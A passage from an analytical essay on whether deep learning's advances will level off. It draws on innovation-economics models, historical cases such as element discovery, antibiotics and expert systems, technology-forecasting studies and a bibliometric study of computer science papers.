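Novelties then keep appearing forever, but they make up a shrinking share of the draws. If ν is larger than ρ, the number of novelties grows in proportion to t and their share settles at a constant. *Dynamics on expanding spaces* (2017) notes that the number of colours grows only logarithmically in Hoppe's urn, an older model without triggering, where new colours can appear but do not lead to others.

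Tria and colleagues compared the model with four large records of human activity. In each, the number of novelties grew with the length of the record, following a power law with an exponent below 1. The exponent was 0.45 for new words in books, 0.56 for new artists on the music site Last.fm, 0.77 for pages that Wikipedia contributors edited for the first time, and 0.78 for tags on the bookmarking site del.icio.us. Doubling the length of the record therefore adds 37% more distinct words or 72% more distinct tags.

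They also tested whether related events cluster. For example, after a user first listened to an artist, more songs by that artist tended to follow soon. The clustering was much stronger than in randomly shuffled versions of the same records. The basic urn model does not reproduce it, but an extended version does by making balls unrelated to the previous draw less likely to come up.

This is good evidence that novelties lead to related novelties in everyday life, but much weaker evidence about technology. A person who discovers a band on Last.fm does not have to invent the music, and Tria and colleagues describe the extension to technological innovation as speculation. The model also does not distinguish between kinds of novelty, such as a new underlying method and another application of an existing one.

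Its growth law would not settle the argument even if it held for research, because it relates the number of novelties to draws, not years. Suppose the amount of research doubles every two years and the exponent is 0.5. The total number of novelties then doubles every four years. Optimists could correctly cite the rising number of new ideas each year, and pessimists the falling share of research that contains one.

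The model suggests that clusters can form without a productive run of discoveries. Tria and colleagues note that ideas too far from existing technology cannot take hold, and give the example of video sharing in the days of 14.4-kilobit modems. When the missing technology arrives, many ideas that depended on it become practical at about the same time. The burst ends when people have worked through those ideas, unless the new products open up enough further possibilities to replace them.

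Those further possibilities are hard to name in advance. *Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's laws are determined by the expansion* (2018) compares this with a child learning to talk, whose first word is fairly easy to guess because there are few candidates, while the hundredth is much harder. A forecaster may therefore have good reason to expect more advances without being able to describe them, and the lack of an obvious next method is only weak evidence that none is coming.

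### When the best ideas go first

The opposite view is that discovery resembles fishing in a lake with a limited stock. Researchers find the biggest and easiest ideas first, so each success leaves less for those who follow. Economists call models based on this view "fishing-out" models.

Random search alone can produce a burst of breakthroughs followed by a long decline. Suppose researchers try one idea after another and the quality of each is random. The tenth idea has a one in ten chance of being the best so far, and the hundredth a one in a hundred chance, whatever the distribution of quality. On average, the first ten ideas will include about 2.9 that set a new record, and the next ninety only about 2.3, even though the researchers and their methods have not changed.

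How quickly better ideas become harder to find depends on how common very good ideas are. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* works through an example based on research by the economist Charles Jones, in which the quality of ideas follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of one. When the best existing technology scores zero, half of new ideas improve on it. When it scores one, about one in six does. When it scores five, researchers have to try more than three million ideas, on average, to find a better one.

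Under these assumptions, a run of successes should lower a forecaster's estimate of the future rate, whereas with the gamma prior every additional discovery raised it. Fishing-out models have some support at the level of the whole economy, where research productivity halves roughly every thirteen years, according to figures cited in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026). Lu, Bao and colleagues object that such models do not allow the pool of ideas itself to shrink, although a dominant method may drive out the alternatives that its successor needs.

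Fishing-out and triggering can both occur, at different levels. A new method may open up a new set of discoveries, which researchers then exhaust. In that case, shrinking gains from one method would be a sign that it is plateauing, but would be little help in predicting when somebody will find the next such method.

### More ideas than anyone can test

New ideas are often combinations of old ones, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly as ideas accumulate. The economist Martin Weitzman built a theory of growth on this in the 1990s, using Edison's light bulb as an example. Edison tried combining thousands of filament materials with the rest of his apparatus before he found one that worked. The bulb then became a component of desk lamps and headlights.

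*Taking a stab at some psychohistory* illustrates the theory with a hundred starting ideas, which form 4,950 pairs. If 1% of the pairs are useful, researchers gain 49 ideas, for a total of 149. They then have 6,076 untried pairs, which add about 61 more ideas. Growth looks modest for several rounds and then accelerates sharply, because the number of pairs rises with the square of the number of ideas.

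Testing every new pair soon becomes too expensive. If each test cost a million dollars, the entire American economy of 2020, worth $21 trillion, could pay for 21 million tests a year. In the example, there are about 1.6 million new pairs in the fifth round but 153 million in the sixth. From then on, most ideas go untested, and progress depends on how many tests society can afford. Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, concluded that the ultimate limit lies less in generating new ideas than in processing the abundance of them into usable form.

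A larger stock of untested combinations of ideas weakens the claim that advances will level off because the ideas have run out. It does not guarantee fast progress, though, because it does not help a field that is already testing as many combinations as it can. In machine learning, testing an idea usually means training a model, so on Weitzman's account the pace of progress depends heavily on the compute and staff available for experiments.

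Jones's model combines the two forces. Better ideas become explosively harder to find, but the number of combinations also explodes, and the two effects offset each other to give steady exponential growth. This result depends on the generous assumption that researchers can sort through all the combinations at no cost and spend money only on the promising ones. If they had to pay to examine each combination, progress would slow.

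Better sorting could therefore speed up discovery for a while. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* reports that Agrawal, McHale and Oettl considered whether artificial intelligence might do the sorting and doubted that it could keep up forever. Just 266 ideas can combine in about 10^80 ways, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. That is a strong argument against searching every combination, but a weaker one against searching only the promising ones, as Edison could when he looked for a filament.

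Derived advances may help direct such a search. *Recombinant Search*, by Bardhi and Callander, presents a model in which researchers generally have to consider everything others have already explored to predict whether a novel idea will work. Derivative research is pivotal in reducing that complexity. On this view, applying deep learning to speech, pictures and proteins also showed researchers what else might work.

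But recombination can continue for a long time without new building blocks. A study of US patents, quoted in Organizations and Markets' *Schumpeterian Recombination and Scientific Progress* (2015), found that inventors kept producing new combinations of technologies at a steady rate while the arrival of new building blocks slowed considerably. In the cluster model, this means λ fell while derived advances continued. The economist Songyuan Teng asks whether recombination crowds out fundamentally new ideas or whether the growing number of possible combinations sustains progress, and theory allows either answer.

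### Two centuries of basic innovations

Economists have tested for clusters using lists of important innovations made since the eighteenth century. The debate began with Joseph Schumpeter, who argued in 1939 that capitalist economies grow in waves of about fifty years, each driven by radical innovations such as the railway. Simon Kuznets replied that this would require radical innovations to cluster, and that Schumpeter had not shown that they did.

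In 1975, Gerhard Mensch claimed that basic innovations clustered in the depressions of the 1880s and 1930s. He argued that companies take a chance on radical ideas only when their old products stop making money. Much of his data came from a book of case studies. According to *Long Waves* (Silverberg, 2003), that book was never meant to be a representative sample and dealt more with inventions than with innovations.

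Kleinknecht (1987), in *Are there Schumpeterian Waves of Innovations?*, agreed that Mensch's data were flawed but defended a broader version of the idea. He merged three lists, including Mensch's, and counted each innovation once for every list it appeared on, reasoning that those on more than one list were more certain to be important. He took his historical periods from earlier work on economic growth and shifted them back by twelve years. Innovations were significantly more frequent in 1881–1901 and 1927–1962 than in the periods between and around them. He found very little evidence of waves before the middle of the nineteenth century.

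The multiple counting creates artificial clusters. An innovation counted three times looks like three innovations, and because the lists often disagreed by a few years about dates, it could even look like a short burst. But Kleinknecht also found similar waves in the separate lists. In one, the average number of innovations per year rose from 0.86 in 1861–1881 to 1.76 in the next two decades, fell to 0.81 in 1901–1927, and rose again to 1.44 in 1927–1962.

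Silverberg raised other objections. Kleinknecht's t-tests assume data that follow a bell curve, while counts of rare events follow a Poisson distribution if there is no clustering. The rate of innovation also rose over time, which makes early and late periods hard to compare. And when researchers divide a random series into periods using a flexible scheme, they may pick out stretches that were high or low by chance. This last objection seems the most serious, although Kleinknecht found that shifting the periods by ten or fifteen years made little difference. The first seems to matter less because averages over twenty years or more are closer to a bell curve than yearly counts are.

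In *Breaking the waves*, Silverberg and Verspagen (2003) based a test on the Poisson distribution. They combined two of Kleinknecht's three lists, counted each innovation once and used the earliest date when the lists disagreed. The resulting series runs from 1764 to 1976, with zero to eight basic innovations a year.

Their method was Poisson regression, which allows the expected number of innovations μ to change smoothly over time. A quadratic trend, for example, has the form

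log μ = a + bt + ct²

where t is the year and a, b and c are constants found by fitting. In a plain Poisson model, the variance around this trend equals μ. They compared it with a negative binomial model, in which the variance is μ + αμ². If α is zero, the two models are the same. If α is positive, years with many innovations and years with very few are both more common than a Poisson process would produce.

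The negative binomial model with a quadratic trend fitted significantly better, so the innovations clustered more than the trend could explain. But Silverberg and Verspagen found no regular cycles and no sign that one cluster helped to bring about the next. The evidence supported only overdispersion, the weakest of the several definitions of clustering they tested. *Breaking the Waves* concludes that believers in innovation-driven long waves had claimed more than the statistics supported.

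Once the trend was removed, an unusually productive year did not make later years more productive, which is discouraging for forecasting. During a cluster, the best guess was a return to the rising trend, rather than a continued fast pace or a compensating slump.

De Groot and Franses (2005), in *Cycles in basic innovations*, reached a contrary finding from the same series, reporting five cycles with lengths of 5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years. They tried 66 different lengths and kept those that fitted best, a method likely to produce some good fits even in random data. Two of the five cycles were not statistically significant in the final model. The record is only about three and a half times as long as the longest cycle. The model also assumes a plain Poisson distribution, so any overdispersion would make the cycles look more certain than they are. Silverberg and Verspagen's more cautious conclusion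 seems better supported.

Still, a failure to find knock-on effects does not prove that there were none. The data cover two centuries but contain few innovations a year, so a moderate effect could be hard to distinguish from random variation. The compilers also had to decide which innovations were basic and when each began, and they gave every item on the list the same weight.

Even more importantly for machine learning, the lists bear on whether one underlying method makes another more likely, but not on how long a single method can keep producing advances. Silverberg points out that Schumpeter expected a radical innovation to attract a swarm of imitations and improvements, which is different from expecting unrelated radical innovations to arrive together. The statistical tests apply only to unrelated innovations. Someone compiling such a list today might include deep learning as one item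 and leave out most of the advances derived from it.

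## Earlier cases in which one method produced many advances

Unlike lists of basic innovations, case histories can show how long a single method stays productive. Chemistry, medicine and artificial intelligence have all had techniques that solved many problems within a few years, then produced fewer advances. A successor sometimes appeared soon afterward, but in other cases took decades.

### Three ways to find an element

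Around 1800 Alessandro Volta built the first battery that could supply a steady current. The chemist Humphry Davy used batteries of this kind for electrolysis, which splits compounds with an electric current. In 1807 and 1808 he isolated sodium, potassium, calcium, magnesium, barium, strontium and boron. *A Brief History of Element Discovery, Synthesis, and Analysis* (Watson, 1963) also credits him with isolating aluminium, which he tried and failed to do.

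When Davy began using electrolysis, chemists had suspected for decades that soda, lime and magnesia contained unknown metals, but had no way to break down such stable compounds. Once those metals had been isolated, electrolysis yielded few new elements for a long time. It produced lithium in 1821 and fluorine in 1886, the latter after more than seventy years of failed attempts. Chemists found more new elements by using potassium, one of the metals electrolysis had already produced. Potassium reacts so strongly that it can displace other elements from their compounds, and in the 1820s chemists used it to isolate silicon, zirconium, aluminium and beryllium.

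Nobody found a new element between 1844 and 1860. The gap ended after Robert Bunsen, a chemist, and Gustav Kirchhoff, a physicist, built a spectroscope in 1859 that used a prism to split the light from a heated sample. Every element gives off its own pattern of coloured lines, so an unfamiliar line meant an unknown element. The University of Waterloo's *Spectroscopy* names caesium, rubidium, thallium and indium as elements that chemists found this way before the periodic table. All four were discovered between 1860 and 1863.

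The next eleven years brought only helium, which astronomers detected in sunlight. Chemists then found ten more elements between 1875 and 1886, although someone in 1874 could reasonably have concluded that the spectroscope was exhausted. Eight of the ten were rare earths, metals so alike that ordinary chemical tests could hardly distinguish them. The spectroscope was not the only reason for these discoveries. Dmitri Mendeleev's periodic table of 1869 had gaps for undiscovered elements, and three of the ten matched his predictions, so a new idea had helped make an old method productive again.

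By 1925, Watson notes, chemists had filled all but four of the periodic table's 92 places. They kept looking for the last four with traditional methods, which could not succeed because those elements have no stable form and do not occur naturally in weighable amounts. Ernest Lawrence's 1931 cyclotron solved the problem by accelerating charged particles to speeds at which they could enter an atomic nucleus and turn it into a different element. Technetium, the first artificial element, followed in 1937. Scientists have now made 29 elements artificially, mostly by bombardment. They had made twelve by 1955 and have added only five since 2000.

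The battery, the spectroscope and the cyclotron all depended on physics, so a forecaster who followed only chemistry would probably have missed all three. New elements also became exponentially harder to find, as did new mammals and asteroids, according to a study by Samuel Arbesman described in *The father of scientometrics* (Marchant, 2010). The number of scientists grew exponentially over the same period. Results can therefore arrive steadily even while the number per scientist falls steeply.

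There are only so many stable elements, so any method of discovering them will eventually stop finding new ones. Nobody knows whether the uses of deep learning are limited in the same way.

### Antibiotics and the problem of rediscovery

Alexander Fleming found penicillin by accident in 1928. Selman Waksman, a soil microbiologist, made the search for antibiotics systematic. In 1937 he noticed that actinomycetes, a group of soil bacteria, stopped other bacteria from growing. *High-Throughput Screening of Biodiversity for Antibiotic Discovery* describes the method he based on this observation. Researchers grow soil bacteria on a plate of jelly, cover them with a second layer containing the germ they want to kill, and look for clear patches where the germ hasn't grown.

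From 1939 onwards, researchers used the method to screen well over 10,000 strains, according to *Antibiotic Discovery*. Early finds included actinomycin and streptothricin, but the biggest success was streptomycin, the first drug that worked against tuberculosis. Drug companies soon copied the method, which needed little more than soil, culture plates and time.

*The Diverse Search for Synthetic, Semisynthetic and Natural Product Antibiotics* lists eight types of antibacterial drug discovered from 1943 to 1945, including tetracyclines, chloramphenicol and the aminoglycosides, the class that includes streptomycin. Waksman's method did not produce all eight, because three were synthetic and another, the cephalosporins, came from a mould. But it led companies to actinomycetes, the source of more than 90% of the antibiotics doctors use.

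Researchers continued to find many new antibiotics into the 1960s. *New Dimensions of Research on Actinomycetes* dates this period from 1950 to 1970, probably because it counts drugs that reached the market. After that, researchers mostly rediscovered known compounds. If one strain in a hundred makes a common antibiotic and one in a million makes a rare one, a search through 10,000 strains will find the common one about a hundred times and has about a 1% chance of finding the rare one.

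The plates also revealed only bacteria that grow quickly in a laboratory and produce plenty of antibiotic. Many soil bacteria do neither, and the method stopped yielding new antibiotics while many in nature were still undiscovered.

By the usual count, companies introduced no major new class of antibiotic between 1962 and 2000, when linezolid, a synthetic drug, went on sale. During that time they kept launching new antibiotics by modifying molecules from the old classes. Anyone judging the industry by its number of new drugs would have thought it healthy, although companies were discovering almost no new classes.

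No comparable method replaced Waksman's. Companies tested large collections of synthetic chemicals and later searched bacterial genomes for drug targets, with little success. *Modern Trends in Natural Antibiotic Discovery* still attributes the declining power of antibiotics partly to a lack of fundamentally new ones. Low profits are part of the reason. Patients take antibiotics for only a week or two, and doctors hold new ones in reserve to slow resistance, so many companies moved to more profitable drugs. Even so, this is probably the best precedent for pessimists about machine learning, because a simple, widely used method stopped producing new classes after about twenty-five years and had no successor despite strong demand.

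### Expert systems

Expert systems, an earlier technique in artificial intelligence, worked in several fields. An expert system consists of if-then rules that programmers collect from human specialists, and a separate program, the inference engine, that chains the rules together to reach a conclusion. DENDRAL, which a Stanford team began in 1965, worked out the structure of chemical compounds. MYCIN diagnosed bacterial infections in the 1970s, and PROSPECTOR assessed mineral deposits. From 1980, XCON checked customers' orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer maker. Developers could sometimes reuse a system's engine for another subject by replacing the rules.

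In the early 1980s, the successes of expert systems were a poor guide to how they would do in new fields. They had worked in chemistry, medicine, geology and manufacturing, and an optimist could have argued, as optimists now do about deep learning, that they would probably work in the next field too. But each new field needed its own handwritten rules, so success in one did little to make the next easier. Specialists also knew things they could not explain. According to Transformer, researchers transcribed hundreds of rules from doctors for the infection program but lost whatever the doctors could not put into words.

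IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* describes Cyc, the most ambitious attempt to scale up the approach. Douglas Lenat began the project in 1984 to give a computer common sense by writing it down as rules. His team had written 24.5 million rules by 2017, but Cyc was still far from general intelligence.

The market crashed in the late 1980s because expert systems needed specialised machines, which could not compete with cheap desktop computers. The crash is therefore weak evidence that the technique had reached its limits, and many businesses still use rule-based software for narrow jobs. Cyc is better evidence because work on it continued for decades after the funding and popularity had gone.

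A rival group had been working on neural networks, the eventual successor to expert systems, since the 1950s, but by the 1990s, IEEE Spectrum reports, both approaches were out of academic fashion. The cheap computers that had ruined the market for expert systems then made it practical to train neural networks with many layers, and the web later supplied the data. The Toronto network won the 2012 ImageNet contest about twenty-five years after the crash. For much of that time, most experts would not have named neural networks as the next big method.

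### From convolutional networks to the transformer

Convolutional networks dominated that contest from 2012 until it ended. The winning entries had the following error rates, where an answer counted as wrong only if the correct label was not among the entry's five best guesses.

| Year | Winning error rate | Reduction from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | – |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 9% |
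| 2012 (first deep network to win) | 15.3% | 41% |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 24% |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 43% |
| 2015 | 3.6% | 46% |
| 2016 | 3.0% | 17% |
| 2017 | 2.3% | 23% |

The winning error rate fell by 3.1 percentage points in 2015 but by only 0.6 in 2016 and 0.7 in 2017. The slowdown is much less clear as a proportion of the remaining errors, since the 2017 reduction was about as large as the one in 2013. The gains had to shrink eventually because an error rate cannot fall below zero and some photographs had wrong or ambiguous labels, so the last results reflected the limits of the contest more than those of convolutional networks. For comparison, a person who practised the task had an error rate of about 5%.

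Language and speech systems in those years typically used a different method, recurrent networks such as the LSTM, which process a sequence step by step. These networks tended to lose information over long sentences. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added attention to a recurrent translation system, so that it could use any word of the original while producing the translation. In 2017 researchers at Google built the transformer, which kept attention but dropped recurrence. The transformer also used shortcut connections, which carry a signal past a layer unchanged and had made it easier to train the very deep network that won the ImageNet competition in 2015.

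The transformer therefore came from the same research community as its predecessors and reused some of their parts. It arrived only five years after the 2012 contest, while recurrent networks were still improving, and it did not depend on help from physicists. This is the most encouraging of the four cases and the closest to the present. How encouraging it is depends on the counting problem, because if deep learning counts as a single method, the transformer was a redesign and deep learning has had no successor in fourteen years.

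Several well-known researchers are already looking for a new technique. An article in Transformer quotes Ilya Sutskever, who calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and thinks research now matters most again. Yann LeCun left Meta and launched AMI Labs to develop systems that learn how the world works. His design predicts a compressed summary of what will happen next rather than every pixel or word. Others are pursuing reinforcement learning with little human-made data. The article finds little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working, so these searches have started before the need is clear, as did the search that led to the transformer.

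### Whether progress follows an S-curve

Forecasts of a plateau often assume that every technology follows an S-curve. Performance improves slowly while engineers learn to use the technology, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears its limits or as companies invest in something else. The usual formula is the logistic curve

P(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

where P is performance, K the ceiling, r the speed of growth and t₀ the date at which performance reaches half the ceiling. Long before t₀ the curve is almost identical to

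K·e^(−r·t₀)·e^(rt)

which is plain exponential growth. The ceiling and the date appear only as a product, so early data cannot separate them. If performance is doubling every year, a ceiling twice as high with a midpoint one year later fits the early record equally well. An S-curve therefore gives little warning of its own plateau until growth has visibly begun to slow.

Many technologies do not follow a single S-curve. In *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005), Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis examined 14 technologies in four markets, including computer memory and printers. They found that the technologies improved in irregular steps, with long periods of no improvement followed by sudden jumps.

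In a larger study, *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, Sood, James and colleagues (2012) then tested which pattern gives better forecasts. They used 804 yearly observations of 25 technologies from six markets, withheld the last five years of each record, and compared several models' predictions for those years. Their own model, Step and Wait, estimates how long a technology's performance will stay flat and how far it will then jump. In the versions that used only past performance, the median error was 5% for Step and Wait, 8% for the logistic curve and 12% for exponential growth. A forecast of no change had an error of 6%, lower than for either smooth curve.

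Long pauses between improvements were normal in these markets. In the model, the average wait was almost twenty years for incandescent lamps and about eleven for optical discs. When an improvement in optical discs came, it typically more than tripled their capacity. Old technologies could also regain the lead. Liquid crystal screens overtook cathode ray tubes in resolution in 1996, fell behind again for a few years, and took the lead permanently in 2001.

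Sood and colleagues also found that technologies with more past improvements had slightly shorter waits for the next one, and no clear difference in its size. This is a rough test of whether technologies steadily use up their potential. If they did, each improvement should have made the next one smaller or later.

Some of the step pattern comes from how the study measured progress. It recorded the best product on sale each year, judged by a single feature such as screen resolution, and assumed that nothing improved between recorded steps. Research under way in laboratories would not have appeared in the data. The study also had no figures for research spending, so it could not show whether progress paused because engineers were stuck or because their work lacked funding. The results weaken the case for treating a pause as a permanent limit, but they do not show that any given pause will end.

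### What happened after a jump

AI Impacts (2015), a research group that studies the future of artificial intelligence, looked for sudden jumps in 38 technological trends, in a survey it updated until 2021. It measured each jump by how many years of earlier progress it equaled. Ten events produced clear jumps of more than 100 years of progress, including the first transatlantic telegraph, nuclear weapons and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. Another 53 produced smaller or less certain jumps.

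When deep learning won the ImageNet contest in 2012, the error rate fell by a little over four years' worth of progress at the previous pace of 2.4 percentage points a year. This estimate is very rough because the earlier record covered only two contests. But deep learning went on to transform most of the field, which suggests that the size of a method's first jump is a poor guide to how much will follow.

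Several trends did move faster afterwards.

| Trend | Event | Pace before | Pace after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest temperature at which a material superconducts | New ceramic material, 1987 | 0.41 degrees a year | 5.7 degrees a year |
| Land speed record | First jet-powered cars | 1.8 mph a year | 164 mph a year |
| Aircraft speed record | Fairey Delta 2, 1956 | 16 mph a year | 129 mph a year |
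| Books produced | Printing press | doubling in 104 years | doubling in 43 years |

Fifteen of the 38 trends changed pace sharply at least once, and in fourteen of those, such a change coincided with a jump. This supports the optimists, because breakthroughs often seem to speed up later progress and not just bring forward progress that would have happened anyway.

The faster progress can be short-lived, however. Most of the rise in the record temperature for superconductors came in about two years, and the record then rose much more slowly. The aircraft speed record set in 1976 stood for decades. The Egyptians went from buildings a few metres high to a 146-metre pyramid within about a century of starting to build on a large scale, and nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

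Jumps did not reliably lead to more jumps. Fourteen of the 20 trends with any jump had at least two, but only two of the 12 with a large, clear jump had another. Longer records are more likely to include several jumps, so even the first figure is weak evidence that one jump leads to another.

AI Impacts found 73 jumps in 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, but only two in six trends that came closer to measuring overall performance. A forecaster who follows one benchmark should therefore expect more jumps, and perhaps more sudden stops, than one who follows overall performance.

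### Inventions that help people invent

Economists have a reason to expect a long run of advances from some technologies and not from others. In *General purpose technologies* (1995), Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg described three traits shared by the steam engine, the electric motor and the semiconductor: many industries could use them, they kept improving, and they made their users' own research more productive. Better chips allowed manufacturers to invent new devices, and sales of those devices paid for better chips.

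In this account, each use of a technology can create demand for improvements that make other uses possible, so the number of uses is not fixed. The process may also start slowly. Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor, and gained little. The big rise in productivity came in the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations, when they had redesigned factories around many small motors. If deep learning resembles electricity, as Lee thinks, its derived advances could continue for decades. But little can be inferred from this about the rate of discovery, because electric motors improved thousands of products without bringing a new source of power any closer.

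In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches studied the spread of hybrid corn, which breeders make by inbreeding separate lines and then crossing them. A cross that thrives in Iowa may fail in Alabama, so breeders had to use this method again to develop corn for each region. Griliches called hybrid corn "the invention of a method of inventing".

His data also show why a plateau in one field is poor evidence that the method itself has plateaued. Adoption followed an S-curve in each region, but the curves started at different times. Around 1940, nearly every farmer in Iowa already grew hybrid corn, while adoption had barely started in much of the South. Similarly, in 2017 image recognition had little room left to improve on its main test, but machines could not yet write convincing text.

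In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation* (2018), Iain Cockburn, Rebecca Henderson and Scott Stern argued that deep learning might be both a general-purpose technology and a method of invention. They compared it with the optical lens, which improved people's eyesight as spectacles but changed science as the telescope and the microscope. Robots, by contrast, mostly did specific jobs. Papers and patents showed a marked shift after 2009 towards learning methods that researchers applied outside computer science, which is evidence of wide use. It remained a conjecture that wide use would also make discovery faster.

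Electrolysis, the spectroscope and Waksman's plates were all methods of invention, and the advances from each slowed down, which is a reason for caution about deep learning. But each served a single kind of search, while deep learning serves many, from protein structures to new materials. Researchers can also use it to look for better machine learning methods, whereas isolating more metals did not help chemists design a cyclotron. If deep learning becomes a large help in finding new underlying methods, the number found per year could rise, and forecasts based on the older cases would be too pessimistic.

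### Cases chosen with hindsight

Histories of technology leave out failures. Historians remember electrolysis and streptomycin because they succeeded, so readers will overestimate how often a promising start leads to a long run of advances and how many advances a typical method produces.

Part of this bias no longer matters for deep learning, because it already has a long list of successes and can reasonably be compared with other productive methods. It is still uncertain how long deep learning will keep producing advances and whether something will replace it, and hindsight distorts judgments about both.

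The historical record favours optimists because it over-represents cases in which a new method replaced the old one. The discovery of the elements makes a good story because electrolysis, spectroscopy and bombardment followed one another. Historians would rarely write about a field that stalled for good after one productive method. Antibiotics are an exception mainly because the lack of a successor became a danger to public health. Even among the remembered cases, the wait for a new method ranged from five years for the transformer to about fifty between Davy's discoveries and the spectroscope.

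The choice of examples has the opposite bias when it comes to duration, because writers looking for a burst of advances prefer methods with a clear end. They tend to leave out the microscope and the transistor because people kept finding uses for them for generations. This makes plateaus look more inevitable than they are.

AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it treats its figures as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar trends. About a third of the trends it studied had a large, clear jump at some point, and the share among ordinary technologies is probably lower.

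A fairer sample would consist of the methods that researchers considered most promising at the time, including those now forgotten. For example, someone could list such methods from 1990 and count how many were still producing advances fourteen years after their first big success.

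## What publication records show about new ideas after a breakthrough

Published papers are less biased by hindsight than case histories because they also include ideas that failed. Lu and colleagues searched them to see what happens after a breakthrough in AI. They conclude that each breakthrough set off a burst of new ideas, and that the field exhausted those ideas faster each time. If they are right, the success of deep learning could itself lower the rate of discovery.

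### Counting ideas in seven million papers

The data come from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, and cover 7.18 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. Software extracted the nouns from every title and abstract. A noun counts as an idea in any year when at least ten papers use it and at least ten use it the year after. The idea is new in the first year it meets this standard and dead once it has missed it for three consecutive years, though it can come back.

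The share of ideas that were new rose sharply after AlexNet, the Toronto network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, and again after the transformer in 2017, but fell after each rise. AI gained more new ideas and lost fewer old ones than other branches of computer science, where the share of new ideas fell below its pre-2012 level. Some of this supports the optimists, since many new lines of work followed both breakthroughs, at least in AI.

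Lu and colleagues also measured how concentrated researchers' attention was. They took the ten most distinctive words from each abstract, meaning words that are frequent there but rare in other papers, and calculated the Gini coefficient of these keywords. This coefficient, which economists usually use to measure income inequality, is 0 if every keyword is equally popular and approaches 1 if a few dominate. It stayed near 0.26 until 2017, then rose to 0.33 by 2025.

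Over the same eight years, AI's share of computer science papers grew from 40% to more than 55%, raising the chance that two randomly chosen papers are both about AI from 16% to about 30%. This growth alone could make attention across computer science more concentrated, even if AI researchers were studying as wide a range of topics as before. The AI category is also broad, and includes work on fuzzy logic, image denoising and QR codes.

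Lu and colleagues labelled 3.7 million authors each year according to whether they published mostly on AI, systems or theory. Of the 918,862 changes of label, 53.81% ended in AI. A share near half can occur with little net movement into AI, because someone who alternates between AI and systems papers changes label every time, and half of those changes end in AI. Up to 46% of all changes could have been departures from AI, which would leave AI a net gain of only about 70,000 moves in 36 years. The net flow still favoured AI in every year. Lu and colleagues describe the typical switcher as mid-career, but in their statistical model the probability of switching peaks about 32 years after a researcher's first paper, which is late in most careers.

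### Curves fitted to each cycle

The claim that ideas run out faster each time rests on the number of active ideas, meaning all those that have ever met the standard and are not currently dead. Lu and colleagues fitted an S-curve to this number:

L(t) = n₀ + K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here t is the year, n₀ the stock of ideas inherited from the previous period, K the further growth the new period can support, r the speed of growth and t₀ the midpoint. After a later date t₁, a factor of e^(−d(t − t₁)) multiplies the curve and bends it downwards at a rate d.

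They fitted the curve separately to the years before 2012, from 2012 to 2017, and after 2017. The ceiling rose with each breakthrough, but at the end of each cycle the number of active ideas dropped below the ceiling, modestly after AlexNet and severely after the transformer. They also see research on large language models starting to drop, but say the period since 2022 is too short for a definite claim.

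The curve fit is the weakest part of the study. The formula has six adjustable constants, and there are at most six annual counts from 2012 to 2017. A curve that flexible can pass close to every point whether or not a ceiling exists. The formula also has a decline built in.

Incomplete data may be a separate problem for the last few years. A noun counts as an idea in 2024 only if enough papers use it in 2025, and the catalogue data are from December 2025, when many of that year's papers were probably still missing. Missing papers would make the stock of ideas look smaller at the end of the period, where the supposed exhaustion is most striking.

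The urn model can produce a falling share of new nouns even though novelties never stop appearing, so such a fall does not necessarily mean that new ideas are running out.

### Whether success uses up variety

Lu and colleagues think a breakthrough combines ideas from several lines of research, so when researchers abandon the alternatives to a winning method, they have fewer ideas from which to build its successor. They compare this with Tasmania, whose people lost bone tools, fishing and cold-weather clothing over several thousand years after rising seas cut them off from mainland Australia. In formal models, such losses occur because the population is too small to pass on every skill. AI has plenty of researchers, but they search in fewer directions when they converge on one method. Fishing-out models, by contrast, leave out how researchers divide their attention.

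The history of neural networks makes the mechanism plausible. A few researchers kept working on them while they were out of fashion, and without that work there might have been no AlexNet. But the same history shows that a neglected idea can survive a long period of consensus against it.

The data do not show that a loss of variety has prevented a breakthrough. Lu and colleagues count large language models as the third breakthrough since 2012, and these models took off about five years after research attention began to concentrate. On that count, five years of narrowing did not prevent another breakthrough. If language models are instead counted as an advance derived from the transformer, only two breakthroughs remain, which is too few to show whether the gaps between them are growing.

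Nouns are also a poor measure of discoveries. "Attention" and "transformer" were almost certainly in use in computer science well before 2017, so the most important method of the period may not have been counted as a new idea at all. A fashionable product name would count as much as diffusion. Lu and colleagues found the same patterns when they counted phrases instead of single nouns, which addresses some of these cases, but phrase counts still don't measure whether an idea works.

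If more of the important work is now secret, published research could look exhausted while discovery continued at the same pace. Companies often keep their best methods to themselves, as OpenAI did with the details of Sora. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists a study of 143,000 AI researchers that found they were increasingly moving from universities to companies. The published work of those who moved became less novel and less cited. They may have had fewer good ideas or stopped publishing them.

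Money is another possible cause. Spending on AI and the compute available for it grew enormously as the transformer spread. High salaries and large grants could have drawn researchers into AI and concentrated their attention even if the transformer had not weakened any rival idea.

Lu and colleagues try to answer part of this objection with structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules. In the 2010s, cryo-electron microscopy, which images frozen molecules, became almost sharp enough to show individual atoms. The method came from academic laboratories rather than one company's research programme, and new ideas in the field rose and then fell in much the same way. The fall began before a leading journal named cryo-electron microscopy its method of the year in late 2015. A second rise began in 2018, when DeepMind first entered AlphaFold, its program for predicting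 protein structures, in an international contest.

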